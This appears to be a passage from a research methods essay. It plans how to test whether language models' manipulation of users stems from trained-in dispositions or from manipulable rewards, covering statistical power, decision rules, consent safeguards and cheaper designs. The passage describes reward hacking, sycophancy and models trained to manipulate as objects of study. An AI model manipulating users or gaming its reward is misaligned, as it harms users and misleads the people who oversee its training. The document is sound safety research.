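Published experiments suggest that the amount of variation between training runs differs widely. Lu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.5 points for the fall in refusals, but they repeated only the later training, not the last stage of pretraining. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that the point at which models began to give harmful advice varied widely between runs. With every method except one, the behavior spread beyond the special mode in at least one run.

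The last row of the table shows what could happen in such a case. If half of the runs end with a manipulation rate of 5% and the other half with 95%, the standard deviation is 45 points. It would then be better to compare methods by how many runs became manipulative and how soon than by their average rates.

#### Studies with one run per condition

With a standard deviation of 8 points, two runs trained in exactly the same way would differ by more than 10 points about 38% of the time. A difference between two runs would have to exceed 22 points to stand out from this variation, and an interaction calculated from four single runs would have to exceed 31 points.

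In Tice and colleagues' single-run comparisons, the aligned-document model's 25-point advantage after post-training would pass the 22-point test, but the surprising 13-point improvement from training on documents about misbehaving AI would not. Scores on their multiple-choice test may vary less between runs than results from conversations do, but nobody can tell without repeated runs.

Any difference between Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions could likewise come from a single lucky or unlucky run of character training. Wei and colleagues evaluated each model five times in their comparison of ways to reduce manipulation. Their error bars, which come from those repeated evaluations, show how precisely they measured those models, not how much the results would differ with a new set of models.

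The same problem arises with tasks. Zaman and colleagues found that 35 of 36 combinations of model and task fitted their proposed division between misstatements and actions. But there were only six tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value was 0.106, which would not normally count as statistically significant. The missing experiment would have the same weakness if it included only two or three new opportunities, however many conversations it used.

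#### The cost of repeating midtraining

Twenty runs started from one midtrained model would share whatever was peculiar about that model. The researchers therefore need 20 separate midtraining runs for each prior, or 60 in total. They can then train a separate copy of each midtrained model on each of the three rewards, which makes 180 reinforcement-learning runs. This also makes the rewards easier to compare, because the copies start out identical.

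Setting the priors during midtraining saves a lot of computing. Tice and colleagues report that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI, so 60 runs would take about 1.2 million hours. Midtraining used about an eleventh of the tokens, so 60 midtraining runs would take roughly 110,000 hours, plus the time needed for reinforcement learning.

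### Deciding in advance what counts

Before looking at the results, researchers should publish their criteria, including the scale on which they will look for an interaction. Otherwise, they could fit almost any outcome to their preferred explanation.

The scale matters because differences in percentage points can look like an interaction where there isn't one. Suppose prior and reward act separately, and the reward multiplies the odds of manipulation by 20 in every model. A model that starts at 1% rises to 17%, a gain of 16 points, while one that starts at 50% rises to 95%, a gain of 45 points. These gains differ only because the models started at different rates. An interaction should count only if the reward multiplies the odds by clearly different amounts in different models. The pilot study would show how many runs are needed to detect such a difference.

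The following rules apply to the models after their longest training. The thresholds are suggestions, but the researchers need to fix some such numbers.

| Result | What it counts for |
|---|---|
| The manipulable reward raises manipulation at least 10 points above the clean reward for every prior, and models with different priors end within 10 points of each other under every reward | The objective-centered account |
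| The manipulative models stay at least 10 points above the honest ones under every reward, and the manipulable reward adds less than 10 points for any prior | The disposition-centered account |
| Prior and reward each change the rate by at least 10 points, and the manipulable reward multiplies the odds by about the same amount for every prior | Both causes, acting separately |
| Prior and reward each change the rate by at least 10 points, and the manipulable reward multiplies the odds at least twice as much for one prior as for another | An interaction |
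| Neither changes the rate by 10 points, or the yoked copies change as much as their twins | Neither account |

Any other pattern would leave the question undecided. The researchers should apply the rules separately to the trained conversations and to the new opportunities, because the reward might have the larger effect in one and the prior in the other.

The penalizing reward helps to interpret manipulation that persists under the clean reward. If the manipulation disappears under the penalty, the disposition is real but training can remove it. Manipulation that persisted under both rewards would be much stronger evidence that it comes from the model's disposition.

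Failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that they are alike. With 20 runs per cell and a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval around a difference would extend about 5 points either way. The experiment could therefore rule out a true gap of 10 points if it measured a gap of 2, but not if it measured a gap of 7.

The results should not count if the documents failed to create different priors, if the clean reward favored manipulation, or if the honest models hardly ever tried manipulation under the manipulable reward. To guard against the last problem, the researchers might require at least 500 rewarded attempts per run.

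### Simulated users, real users and consent

The training itself should use simulated users. It requires many thousands of conversations, some with models that are learning to manipulate, and exposing real people to those models would be hard to justify. Simulated users also make the clean reward easier to build.

An assistant trained with simulated users will learn whatever works on the simulator, which may not work on people. The researchers should therefore train with one simulator, test with another, and then test some of the finished models on people.

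A test on people needs far fewer models but many participants. Shen and colleagues repeated their study of hidden aims with a different AI model and 115 new participants. Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale in both versions, but the standard deviations were 21 and 22 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 300 people per group. Each group could use ten models, with 30 people talking to each, so that the result did not depend on a single training run. Shen and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, so 600 participants would cost around $2,400 at that rate. If the ten models in a group differed much from one another, the study would need more models as well as more people.

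Akbulut and colleagues provide a tested procedure. Participants chatted with the model for at least five turns, then watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. The results differed between the US, the UK and India, so findings from one country might not apply elsewhere.

The missing experiment would need stronger safeguards, because its models could invent tactics that no researcher had approved. Before people agree to take part, the researchers should tell them that an AI system may try to influence them unfairly, but need not say how. The choice participants make should have low stakes, such as how to spend a small bonus on fictional streaming plans, and the study should exclude people who are especially vulnerable. A moderator could block dangerous messages before participants see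 them and still count them as manipulation attempts. After the debriefing, the researchers should ask participants about their beliefs again to check whether the influence has worn off, and let anyone withdraw their data.

These precautions would make the test less realistic. Someone who expects manipulation may resist it, so the study would probably underestimate how well the tactics work on unsuspecting users. But both groups would receive the same warning, so the comparison between them would still be fair.

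### Model size and cheaper versions

Larger models may manipulate more skillfully, but a recipe for creating a prior may not work at every size. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their midtraining on a 120-billion-parameter model. The same recipe was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. If a larger model seems less affected by its prior, the midtraining documents may have failed to create one, so each size would need its own pilot.

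The amount of earlier training matters too. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the final 500 million tokens almost disappeared when the model had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Documents that change a lightly trained research model could have little effect on a commercial one.

Researchers who can't do 180 runs could start with two priors, manipulative and honest, and two rewards, manipulable and clean. With a standard deviation of 8 points, they would still need 20 runs per cell, or 80 in total, to detect a 10-point interaction. If they only want to know whether prior and reward each matter on average, five runs per cell, or 20 in total, would be enough, because every run counts toward both estimates. But they could not then tell whether the reward affects honest and manipulative models differently.

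They could also replace midtraining with Khursheed and colleagues' lighter method, which used only 25 million tokens of documents and about 5,000 example answers per character, and trained a small set of added parameters. But this method starts from a finished assistant, so the experiment would test dispositions added late and provide less evidence about those acquired in pretraining.

Researchers could save further work by using existing environments. The medical conversations in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* are open source and already include a reward for sycophancy, so researchers would only need to add the priors and a clean reward. However, the experiment would measure flattery, which is not always manipulation.

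Wei and colleagues' courtroom is a better starting point, because it already has a manipulable reward, a penalty and a fixed record for checking claims. It still needs a model that starts out manipulative and a reward that manipulation can't affect. To create that reward, a separate juror could read the full record before the trial and estimate the probability of guilt. The prosecutor would argue its case as before, then privately predict the juror's estimate, and would be rewarded only for the accuracy of that prediction.

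Whichever version they choose, researchers could begin by running a single cell ten times to learn how much the runs vary. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the measured standard deviation were 8 points, the true value could plausibly lie between 5.5 and 14.6. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 10 runs per method if the true value were 8, but about 33 if it were 14.6.
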